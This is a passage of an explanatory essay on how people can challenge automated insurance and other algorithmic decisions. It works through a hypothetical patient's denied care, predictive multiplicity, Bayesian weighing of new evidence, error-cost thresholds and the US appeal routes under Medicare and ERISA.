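None of these explanations is enough to tell whether the decision is right. The person has to compare the explanation with a belief about how such decisions should work, such as that similar people should get similar answers. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on data about 1,000 German loan applicants. It rejected a person who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances. Most people would conclude that something is wrong with the model.

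The person may well be right about how decisions should work, but Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even then, a conflict between that belief and an explanation of the model's decision shows only an error somewhere near the case. With counterfactuals and Anchors, the conflict can show that the model gives the wrong decision for some similar set of inputs. With LIME, it can show only that some nearby probability estimate is off, which may not change any decision.

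One of their counterexamples, adapted to insurance, shows how this happens. Suppose a single measure x, ranging from 0 to 1, equals the true probability that a patient needs care. The insurer's threshold is 0.50, so it should cover patients above that and refuse the rest. But its faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.50 and as 2 − 2x when x is 0.50 or higher.

A patient with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the insurer refuses to pay. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that with x = 0.26 the estimate would have been 0.52 and the insurer would have paid. She objects that patients this similar should get the same answer. She is right, but the insurer should refuse both, because their true probabilities are only 0.20 and 0.26. The error is approving the patient with x = 0.26, and correcting it would not help the first patient.

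An explanation may still justify a review. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down after personality tests. If a better test score would have got him an interview, that supports his complaint, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered the score and had little bearing on the work. If changing a feature that the law forbids employers to consider, such as race, would have changed the decision, they think that counterfactual might be a sufficient basis by itself. That would be an objection to discrimination, though, which can succeed even if the prediction is accurate.

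Companies can also choose which explanation to give, because many different changes could reverse the same decision. A company that wants to avoid a challenge can pick a harmless explanation. Huang and Grote therefore want the affected person to choose what to test.

### Equally good models that disagree

When developers train a model, they make many choices that the data do not determine, such as which past cases to sample and which random numbers to start from. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give different answers about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

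Suppose Ruth's insurer repeats its training process and obtains 200 models that are as good as the one it uses. Of these, 150 would refuse her and 50 would approve. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the following result, assuming that her recorded data are accurate and that the insurer has no good reason to think its chosen model better than the others:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

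For Ruth, the smaller share is 50 out of 200 models, or 25%. If her features warrant a refusal, the 50 models that approve her are wrong. If her features warrant approval, the 150 models that refuse her are wrong, which is 75%. Either way, the chance of error is at least 25%. An estimate of the smaller share from a limited number of models tends to be somewhat too low.

This number is the chance that a model drawn at random from the insurer's process would get Ruth's case wrong, not the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. If her features do warrant a refusal, all the errors are in models that the insurer did not use. The bound is also the smaller of two shares, so it cannot exceed one half and can never show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. Freiesleben and colleagues list predictive multiplicity among the grounds that can justify reversal, but their theorem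 better supports a review. An insurer whose process has at least a one-in-four chance of misjudging a patient should have a person look at her case.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) recommend much the same in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They call the smaller share the conflict ratio and advise organisations to involve a human when it is high. Ruth would then get a review without appealing.

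The calculation need not take much computing power. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested it on artificial data, where they knew which cases were truly ambiguous. Two hundred models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, came close to the right answer, while ten thousand models trained on identical data did not reveal much of the disagreement. An insurer that varied only the technical settings could therefore make its decisions look more stable than they are.

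How often good models disagree varies widely. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of one layer. The share of images on which a group disagreed ranged from 1.2%, for one type of model classifying blood cells, to 50%, for another classifying breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound models had only 546 training images. All the models in a group misclassified some of the same images, so a patient can get a wrong answer even when the models agree.

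In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement in data from Catalan prisons. They built 78 models to predict whether a released prisoner would return to prison for a new offence. Two models picked at random gave the same answer about 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people. Most of the disagreement involved people close to the threshold.

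These results also depend on what counts as "equally good". For these figures, Singh and Castillo kept their search within 1% of the best result. In their main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which allows more disagreement between models. An insurer would have reason to argue for a narrow tolerance and a patient for a wide one, so someone needs to set the tolerance before the dispute begins.

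Singh and Castillo would go further than a review and settle the disagreement in the prisoner's favour, by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal". They compared the rule with a single model of the same general type, using people released in 2019. Accuracy rose from about 65% to 71%, and the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 28%, but the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17% to 31%.

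Freiesleben and colleagues defend this rule for punitive decisions, where overestimating risk harms the person being judged. A wrongful denial similarly harms a patient, so there is a reasonable argument for extending the rule to insurance. Ruth would get her care, because 50 models approve it. But an insurer that trained enough models might find one that approved almost anybody. The rule would need a fixed number of models, and the researchers sensibly ask that companies choose the comparison models without looking at the person's data.

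The insurer could instead try to remove the disagreement between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes finding the two models that differ most, checking both against known outcomes not used to train either, and correcting the one that did worse on the disputed cases. The process is then repeated with other pairs. The paper reports that its methods reduce disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive, and argues that the combined prediction is harder to challenge than any single model's.

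If real outcomes support the corrections, Ruth loses one argument but gets a better prediction. But comparing models will not reveal a blind spot they share, because they will not disagree about it. Haghighat and colleagues also describe an optional step that reverses the recorded outcome of training cases the models confidently get wrong. Some of those records will be mistakes, but others may accurately describe unusual patients whose needs the models cannot predict.

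### Wrong data and what-if access

An error in the record gives Ruth a stronger case. Suppose her file records that she can walk 40 metres with a frame, but she can walk only four. With the correct distance, the model scores her need for care at 0.57, which is above the threshold, so the insurer should reverse its denial.

Freiesleben and colleagues state the general rule. If a model makes the correct decision whenever its inputs are accurate, then a person can show that a decision was wrong by proving that the recorded values were inaccurate and that the true values lead to a different decision. An insurer could dispute the assumption that the model is correct only by questioning its own model, which would also undermine the denial.

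Ruth needs to prove both that the recorded distance is wrong and that the error changed the decision. A therapist's measurement can establish the error, but the insurer could reply that entering the correct distance into the model would still have led to a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose what-if access, which lets a person enter a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's estimate for each.

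People need to see their records to correct errors in them. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants directly to confirm their records, so that the bank can correct any errors and run the application again. Ruth's insurer could do the same without giving her access to the model.

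*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a broader right to test the system. After an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered copies of their case to the same version of the model that produced the decision. In one invented example, Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference but would not automatically have to reverse the rejection.

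That is the right result, because the two tests show different things. Ruth's corrected walking distance is accurate, so the insurer should have used the new estimate from the start. Maria did not graduate in 2011, so her test does not establish what her score should have been. It does show that the model responds to something that may be a stand-in for age, which is a good reason for a review.

Someone with what-if access who can submit enough queries may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people, so these proposals limit the number of queries. Patients may also not know what to test. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with medical, legal and statistical knowledge could help them choose.

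A human reviewer can also introduce false information, as the remote assistant in Austin appears to have done. Ruth has weeks to correct a wrong walking distance, but someone has to correct a wrong answer to a waiting car before the car moves.

### Overruling evidence

Now suppose that Ruth's record is accurate and that 0.30 is a fair estimate of her need for care based on everything in the record. Her therapist reports that she has fallen twice in the past week, but the model has no input for falls. The report is overruling evidence if counting the falls would change the decision.

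The reviewer first needs to know how strongly the report points towards a need for care. Suppose that, among patients with records like Ruth's, 40% of those who need further care have a report of this kind, compared with 10% of those who do not. The report is then four times as common among patients who need the care, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Bayes' rule combines this with the model's estimate:

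- Odds before the report: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43
- Odds after the report: 0.43 × 4 = 1.71
- Probability after the report: 1.71 ÷ (1 + 1.71) = 0.63

The new probability is above 0.50, so the insurer must now pay under its own rule, and the reviewer should reverse the denial even if the model made no mistake with the information it had. There is still a 37% chance that Ruth does not need further care, so the reversal could turn out to be wrong, but it is the better decision on the evidence.

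Starting from 0.30, any likelihood ratio above about 2.3 raises the probability past 0.50, so the reviewer does not need to know that the ratio is exactly 4. Whether the report adds new information matters more. If Ruth's recorded mobility score already reflects her poor balance, the falls may have a likelihood ratio of only 2. The probability would then be 0.46, and the denial would stand.

Reviewers will often have no measured ratio. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the person then has to argue why the new fact matters, and that the two sides may end up negotiating. Sometimes the medical reasoning is clear enough without a number. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan for whom a model predicts chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in their example leaves him with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply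 to him. In a nursing home case, the missing fact may be that nobody at home can help the patient.

The general argument for accepting such evidence is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem. If a decision-maker has the best possible predictions both with and without the extra evidence, using it should not increase the expected number of factually wrong decisions.

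Their proof works for a threshold of 0.50 but not for every threshold. For example, an insurer with a threshold of 0.25 would refuse 100 patients who each have a 0.20 probability of needing care, and would make 20 errors. If new evidence then divided them into 50 patients at 0.30 and 50 at 0.10, the insurer would cover the first group, 35 of whom do not need the care, and refuse the second, five of whom do. Its errors would rise from 20 to 40.

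Using all the evidence is still justified if the insurer weighs its errors by the harm they do. A threshold of 0.25 implies that a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as an unnecessary approval. If an unnecessary approval counts as one unit of harm, the original 20 wrongful refusals add up to 60 units, while the new errors add up to 50.

The theorem compares a decision-maker who sees a given kind of evidence for everyone with one who does not. In an appeal, however, patients send the evidence that helps them. If Ruth's therapist also tested her balance and found it good, the reviewer needs that result as well as the report of the falls. A fair reviewer should ask for the relevant records on both sides before changing the estimate.

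### Limits of the framework

Ruth's case takes the insurer's aim and threshold as given. If the insurer had set the threshold at 0.70, her new probability of 0.63 would not be enough, and the framework would give her no ground for complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave aside ethical objections that the insurer's aims are faulty or incomplete. The law can fill part of this gap. For example, Medicare Advantage plans must follow Medicare's coverage criteria, so a reviewer can hold them to those criteria as well as to their own policies.

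The framework works best when both sides benefit from the right answer. A bank gains a good customer when it learns that an applicant will repay, but an insurer has to pay for care if it finds that a patient needs it. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out what should happen when interests conflict, including who should provide the evidence. An independent reviewer is therefore more important in insurance, because an insurer may prefer not to act on good evidence.

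Companies may also refuse to provide what people need to challenge a decision, because training comparison models costs money and what-if queries could expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company cannot support a proper challenge, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't give patients access to the data. The families suing UnitedHealth waited more than two years for an order giving them access to internal documents. People injured by a driverless car may similarly depend on records held by the manufacturer.

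This problem affects overruling evidence less than any other ground for reversal. Ruth's therapist can give her the report of her falls without the insurer's permission. Ruth would need the model's estimate and the threshold to do the exact calculation, but she can make the clinical argument without them.

Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. Success included settlements of $50,000 or more. When challengers had access, the quality of the company's explanation made almost no difference to how often they succeeded.

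These figures do not show that access causes people to win. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Stewart, who classified all the cases alone, says such selection almost certainly explains part of the gap. Even with full access, six cases against online platforms failed because US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

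Europeans may already have stronger rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people contest certain automated decisions, give their point of view and obtain human intervention. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that these rights should cover access to one's own data, what-if queries and information about predictive multiplicity, but Article 22 does not specify what a person may demand when contesting a decision. It also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves open the loophole that Wagner described.

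## Weighing circumstances that the system was not built to count

Ruth's falls mattered because they changed the estimate of her need for care. Other circumstances can matter even if the estimate stays the same. If Ruth lives alone, her probability of needing more care may still be 0.30, but a mistaken refusal would harm her more than it would harm someone with a daughter at home.

An optimisation criterion is the quantity that designers set a system to make as large or as small as possible, such as the average error of its predictions. It misses something when two outcomes get the same score despite a difference that matters. There are four ways this can happen:

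| What is missing | In a nursing-home case | In driving |
|---|---|---|
| The real aim, because the target is only a stand-in for it | The model predicts how long similar patients stayed, not how long they needed to stay | A company counts crashes when it wants to know how safely its cars behave |
| Harm to third parties | A frail husband will have to lift the patient | A stopped car delays a fire engine |
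| The right balance between two kinds of error | A wrongful refusal counts the same as an unneeded stay | An unneeded stop counts the same as driving into danger |
| Experience of the situation | The patient has a condition that past records do not contain | A police officer waves traffic through a red light |

### When cost stands in for need

The best-known example of a misleading target comes from software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It did not approve or refuse claims. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and compared them with the patients' later health and medical costs.

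The software predicted the coming year's medical spending without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital selected patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors.

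They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The researchers trained new models with different targets on the hospital's data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The drawback was that the group chosen by predicted chronic conditions accounted for less of all spending, 12.1% compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by predicted cost.

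Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors received information from the records of patients who scored above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and that difference could easily be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. These simulations leave out administrative factors that also affected enrolment. Still, a doctor who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice an error that appears only in a comparison of thousands of patients.

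Regulators have addressed only part of the problem. A model that predicts costs from each patient's own claims could arguably satisfy Medicare Advantage's rule on individual circumstances. According to KFF, the Trump administration did not finalise rules proposed in 2024 that dealt directly with bias in these plans' use of AI. A few states have acted themselves, including Washington, which requires insurers to apply such tools "fairly and equitably".

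Even a health outcome can be a poor target for a model to predict. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because such patients had done well after doctors gave them much better care. A doctor deciding who needs that care wants to know what would happen without it. A model of nursing-home stays could have a similar fault if it learned from patients who went home because their insurer stopped paying.

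### Fire engines and police officers

A driverless car that stops outside a burning building has avoided a crash, but it can endanger the people inside if it blocks the next fire engine. In the opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) cites research in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. That count leaves out cars that block emergency crews or pass school buses. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. A company's cars could have a good crash record even if their software gave such delays no weight, though the gap in the statistics does not prove that any company's software works this way.

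Even if designers weighed every harm correctly, they may have had few examples of an officer waving traffic through a red light, so the car's average record is weak evidence of how it will respond. Tsipursky wants manufacturers to show how their vehicles behave when emergency directions conflict with ordinary rules. Stopping can be the wrong response when the road has to stay clear, as during the San Francisco power failure of December 2025.

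Unfamiliar cases can also build up slowly as the population changes. Recht (2025) notes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that medical risk assessments may stay unchanged for decades, although these changes make them ineffective within years. A reviewer should therefore ask when the developers last checked the model, as well as whether the patient has an unusual condition.

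### Pricing the two kinds of error

Ruth's threshold of 0.50 treats the two errors as equally bad, and a short formula gives the right threshold for any other costs. Let p be the probability that a patient needs the care. The expected cost of refusing is p times the cost of a wrong refusal, and the expected cost of approving is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong approval. Approving is therefore better when:

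p > cost of a wrong approval ÷ (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong refusal)

If the harm of a wrong approval is 1 and the harm of a wrong refusal is 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20. At 0.30, refusing Ruth has an expected harm of 1.2 and approving her has an expected harm of 0.7, so the insurer should approve her even without new facts. The four-to-one ratio is only an illustration. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) uses the same ratio for a hypothetical test.

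A reviewer does not need to know exactly how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong approval. Approval is the better choice for Ruth whenever a wrong refusal is more than about 2.3 times as bad (0.70 ÷ 0.30). To include new evidence, the reviewer can multiply the odds of need by the likelihood ratio of the evidence and then by the cost ratio, and approve if the result is above 1. With equal error costs, a report of falls with a likelihood ratio of 2 was too weak to justify approval. If a wrong refusal is even 1.25 times as bad as a wrong approval, the result is 0.43 × 2 × 1.25, or about 1.07, and Ruth should get the care.

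Living alone could affect either part of this calculation. It might make Ruth more likely to need a facility, because nobody at home can help her wash or stand. It might also make a wrong refusal worse, because nobody would find her if she fell. A reviewer may count both effects but must not count either twice. *The threshold model revisited*, which discusses the medical version of this formula, likewise distinguishes cases where the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent from cases where they are not.

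Doctors have had formal versions of this rule since the 1970s, and it can justify acting on a small risk. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) mentions an American guideline that recommended considering a preventive drug once a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer passed 1.66%. Under the simple formula, that threshold would suit a panel that considered failing to treat a woman who needed it about 59 times as bad as treating one who didn't.

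Making an exception to a system's rules can harm third parties. American organ procurement organisations normally offer a donated kidney to compatible patients in order of priority. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors went unused, and many of these probably could have been transplanted but deteriorated during the search for a recipient. An organisation can place a kidney faster by departing from the priority order, but it then bypasses patients with a higher priority.

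Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, give that unfairness a numerical weight. In their main analysis, they treat needlessly bypassing the list as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and risking its loss. The system therefore recommends the normal order only if the kidney has at least a two-thirds chance of being accepted within the first 100 offers.

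It also checks whether uncertainty about that chance could change the recommendation. If all plausible values fall on one side of the threshold, the system acts. Otherwise, it can defer the case to a person. In tests on past data, its two simple models together settled 93.5% of cases and left 6.5% for further review. However, the range can be narrow even for an unfamiliar case. The researchers left out the years that COVID-19 disrupted, so their model was not trained on data from a pandemic.

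### Who may change the threshold

Suppose two reviewers handle appeals from patients who all have a 0.30 probability of needing care. One considers a wrong refusal and a wrong approval equally bad, and refuses everyone. The other considers a wrong refusal four times as bad as a wrong approval, and approves everyone. The result then depends entirely on which reviewer handles the appeal, although neither has made a factual mistake.

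For this reason, one reviewer should not change the threshold for one patient. The body that sets policy should choose and publish it, because the choice affects every patient and everyone who pays premiums. The threshold can still differ between patients. Dominitz and Manski point out that the best threshold can vary with a patient's characteristics, whereas guidelines commonly use one conventional figure. A plan could use 0.50 for patients with help at home and 0.20 for those who live alone and cannot get out of bed unaided. The reviewer would then decide the factual question of which group Ruth belongs to.

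Dominitz and Manski also show that the right threshold for an accurate model can be wrong for a flawed one. The policy body therefore needs to test the model and threshold together on many cases, which a reviewer with a single file cannot do.

The main objection is that the insurer may set the threshold itself, and it saves money by setting it high. A reviewer who thinks the threshold is unjust needs a way to report this to someone outside the claims department. If a plan covers "medically necessary" care without stating a probability, its reviewers have to use their own thresholds. Writing down the consequences they are weighing would at least let others see where they disagree.

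### Individual justice and the broken leg

A published threshold still treats people as members of groups. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines the idea of individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

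1. A just decision takes account of whatever is relevant in the person's own case.
2. An automated system with fixed inputs gives the same answer to everyone whose inputs are the same.
3. No fixed set of inputs can include every relevant difference between people.
4. A human can notice a difference that nobody anticipated and judge whether it matters.
5. Individual justice therefore needs human judgment somewhere in the process.

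The fourth step is the weakest. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in its favour in 1954. In it, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should abandon the table's prediction. Meehl accepted that clinicians can spot such exceptions, but he insisted on checking how often they are right when they claim to have found one.

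Evidence supported Meehl's caution. Recht describes a review, published in 2000, of 136 comparisons between human experts and mechanical rules. The experts were substantially more accurate in fewer than 6% of them. Recht explains that the terms of the comparison nearly guarantee this result. If both sides have the same data and are scored on average success, the best possible prediction for each group of identical records depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. An expert who treats two identical records differently can do better only by luck.

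That result is a much stronger argument against overriding on a hunch than against overriding on new facts. Refusing all 100 patients with Ruth's record produces about 30 errors. If a reviewer approves 20 of them on a hunch unrelated to need, about six of the 20 will need the care, and the total rises to 38 errors. The overrides reduce errors only if more than half of the patients approved this way need care. Half is the right threshold when wrongly refusing care and wrongly approving it are equally bad. If one is worse than the other, the threshold changes, and the share who need care must exceed the new threshold for the overrides to be worthwhile.

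A broken leg passes this test easily because it is obvious and makes the usual pattern irrelevant. Most circumstances in an appeal are less decisive. A reviewer who says a patient "seems frailer than the file suggests" should be able to name what is missing from the file.

The first step also faces an objection from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that a person's chances depend on the pattern of his own life and never on how often other people reoffend. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied that if every patient were unique in this sense, doctors could not learn from earlier patients either. Hill's reply counts against a ban on all generalisation, but not against the more modest claim that general knowledge sometimes leaves out the decisive fact.

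### Consistency and favouritism

Human judgment can also be unfair. The British judge Sales (2023) pointed out in *Information Law and Automated Governance* that a person cannot check each new decision against all past ones and may act on whim without realising it. Binns also warns that some people may receive human judgment while others receive only the automated answer. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the software prompted doctors to consider only patients who scored above the 55th percentile, so doctors might never review a sick patient with a lower score.

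People who can describe their circumstances well, or have a relative who can, have an advantage in an appeal. Two patients may both live alone, but only one may think to mention it. Reviewers can reduce this advantage by asking every patient the same questions, including who is at home and whether that person can lift the patient. Reviewers should also ask whether they would reach the same decision if the facts had arrived in a dull form letter.

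Exceptions can also become so common that they replace the rule. If 300 of every 1,000 refused patients live alone and reviewers approve them all, the insurer has a new policy that nobody has examined or budgeted for. Kidney allocation shows the risk of informal exceptions. Pollack and colleagues cite research that found socioeconomic differences among the people who received kidneys out of sequence, even though the practice has a good purpose.

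If an exception is common, the rule should include it so that it also covers patients who never appeal. Reviewers should therefore record each exception in terms that someone else could apply, and the policy body should look for exceptions that recur. Reviewers would still use their own judgment in rare circumstances that nobody has yet thought to include in the rule.

### What a reviewer may not weigh

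Some circumstances matter morally but give a reviewer no legal ground to act. If a plan covers skilled nursing but excludes help with washing and dressing, it does not cover that help even for a patient who lives alone. Living alone can still be relevant to whether the patient could safely receive the skilled care at home. The newer state laws offer little help with exclusions because, as KFF explains, almost all of them focus on individual decisions about medical necessity. A reviewer who finds an exclusion cruel can report it, but pretending that the treatment falls outside the exclusion would be rewriting the contract for one member.

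Traffic law gives a remote assistant even less discretion. A passenger's missed flight or a line of impatient drivers cannot justify passing a school bus that is loading children. A police officer's direction is different because it changes what the law requires at that moment. The assistant may help establish that the person in the road is an officer, but may not disregard a red light because the junction looks empty. Tsipursky argues that regulators should know exactly which actions a remote assistant can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw that authority.

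### An order of questions for the reviewer

The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Does the contract or the law settle this case whatever the circumstances? If so, apply it and report any injustice to the people who can change it.
2. Is the record accurate, and does it leave out a fact that would change the estimate? Correct the estimate before considering anything else.
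3. Does the system predict what the decision is really about? If it predicts cost or past length of stay, look for direct evidence of need.
4. Is this situation unlike the cases used to build or test the system? If so, give its estimate little weight and prefer the choice that someone can most easily reverse.
5. Who else will bear the consequences, and do the rules allow their interests to count?
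6. Has the policy body set a threshold for people in this position? Apply it if so, and refer the question upwards if the error costs look wrong.
7. Would the same reason justify the same decision for a patient who had not raised it? Write the reason down so that another reviewer could use it.

A remote assistant with a few seconds to answer cannot work through seven questions, so the company has to settle most of them beforehand. The assistant then has to report what is visible and keep the car stopped if the picture is unclear, unless the car is blocking an emergency crew.

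## How far a reviewer's authority over an insurer reaches

A reviewer who works through those questions may conclude that a denial is wrong but lack the power to correct it. That power has five parts, and the law often gives a reviewer only some of them.

- The standard of review is whether the reviewer decides the case afresh or defers to the first decision unless it was unreasonable.
- Binding force means that the insurer must obey the result.
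- The remedy is what the reviewer can order. It may be only the disputed benefit, or also compensation for the harm that the refusal caused.
- Reach is whether a ruling helps other people whom the same system refused.
- Independence depends on who appoints the reviewer and who pays.

The table applies four of these parts to the stages open to American patients. It leaves out reach because each ruling in the first four stages settles only one patient's claim. A court can rule for a whole group, but only if it lets patients sue as a class.

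| Stage | Standard of review | Binds the insurer? | Remedy | Who appoints and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal, private plan | Afresh | Yes, as its own decision | The disputed benefit | The plan or its administrator |
| External review | Afresh | Yes, and it must pay at once | The disputed benefit | The insurer or plan pays; a state body assigns the reviewer, or the plan rotates cases among several |
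| Independent review, Medicare Advantage | Afresh | Yes | The disputed benefit | The federal Medicare agency |
| Administrative law judge, Medicare | Afresh | Yes, unless a higher level reverses | The disputed benefit | The federal government |
| Federal court, employer plan | Often defers | Yes | The benefit, but no damages for how the plan handled the claim | The federal government |

### Internal appeals and external review

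The federal rule for employer plans, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Claims procedure*, forbids the reviewer of an internal appeal from deferring to the original denial. The reviewer may not be the person who made the denial or that person's subordinate. If the case turns on medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a suitably trained health professional who took no part in the first decision. The reviewer must also consider everything the patient submits, even if nobody looked at it the first time, so a patient can introduce new evidence that might overturn the denial.

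A companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) bars private plans and insurers from hiring, paying, promoting or dismissing claims staff or medical experts according to how likely they are to support denials. The rule formally protects reviewers' freedom to disagree, which the state sign-off laws do not, but a patient would need the company's personnel records to prove a breach.

An employer health plan can require at most two internal appeals before the patient may sue. It can require arbitration only as one of those two appeals, and the patient can still sue afterwards. A letter rejecting an appeal must mention that voluntary mediation may be available, but this requirement doesn't entitle the patient to a mediator.

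External reviewers have more power. Under the federal process, they are not bound by the plan's conclusions. They weigh the medical records, the treating doctor's recommendation and professional guidelines, and they may set aside the insurer's criteria if those criteria conflict with the plan's terms or the law. A reviewer in a case like Ruth's could reject the insurer's threshold of 0.50 if the plan's wording did not support it. The insurer has five business days to hand over the documents behind its denial. If it misses that deadline, the reviewer may reverse the denial for that reason alone.

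The reviewer also determines whether a denial involves medical judgement, which matters because insurers can describe the same refusal in different ways. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a plan covers 30 physical therapy visits and pays for more only if they are medically necessary. The plan refuses a patient's 31st visit and tells her that she has reached the maximum. She can still get external review, even though the refusal sounds like a contract limit, because coverage of further visits depends on medical necessity under the plan's terms.

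Reviewers are less independent for some patients than for others. Under state processes, the state or another independent body must assign the reviewer. Under the federal process, which many self-insured employer plans use, the plan hires at least three review organisations and rotates cases among them. The plan is not allowed to reward them for upholding denials, but an organisation that wants its contract renewed still has some reason to favour the plan.

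### Medicare's levels of appeal

The Medicare Advantage sections of the Code of Federal Regulations set out five levels of appeal: the plan's own reconsideration, an independent reviewer, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal court. A patient can reach the administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within a government agency, only if the amount in dispute meets a minimum, which was $180 in 2022.

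The plan has no say in who conducts the independent review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reconsideration by an independent entity* requires the reviewer to be an outside body under contract to CMS and makes the plan a party to the case. The current contractor is C2C Innovative Solutions. Its *Part C QIC Reconsideration Procedures Manual* (2026) sets out how plans submit statements that they have carried out its decisions, so there is at least some check that patients who win get the benefit.

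Dolores Millam won only when her case reached a judge. She would have been much less likely to win if each level of appeal deferred to the one below. But a win may not protect even the same patient for long, because the plan can issue a new notice ending her coverage. Mrs. S in Connecticut had to appeal six such notices.

### ERISA, the law on employer plans

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs benefits that private employers provide. It overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans but lets states regulate insurance. State insurance law therefore applies to an insurer that sells an employer a policy. Many employers instead pay claims from their own funds and hire a company only to administer them. States may not treat such a self-insured plan as an insurance company, so, as KFF explains, most state insurance laws do not apply to it. As a result,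 two employees with cards from the same insurer may have different rights.

ERISA promises a "full and fair" review, which mainly means a denial with reasons, access to the records and a fresh internal appeal. These rights are useful, but the consequences of violating them are mild. The Supreme Court held in *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987) that ERISA displaces state claims for bad faith, which would otherwise let a policyholder seek extra damages for an insurer's unreasonable conduct. Schwarcz (2026) notes in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* that a patient in an employer plan can recover the benefits due but no damages for how the plan handled the claim, "no matter how egregious".

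If an employer plan wrongly refuses to cover $40,000 of nursing care, a patient who borrows the money and stays in the nursing home can sue for the $40,000, but one who can't borrow it, goes home and loses a leg has no bill to recover and can't sue for the loss of the leg. The plan therefore risks least when it refuses care to people who can't afford to pay for it up front.

If a patient sues, the judge may also defer to the plan's decision. The opinion in *Cogdell v. Reliance Standard Life Insurance Company* (2026), a disability benefits case, explains that a federal court must usually defer if the plan gives its administrator discretion over claims and the administrator effectively exercises it. The judge then asks whether the denial was arbitrary, which is a much easier test for the plan to pass than whether it was right. If the evidence shows a 63% chance that a patient needs care, as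 it did for Ruth after her falls, a reviewer deciding the case afresh would approve the care. A deferring judge could decide that the other 37% leaves room for reasonable disagreement and uphold the denial.

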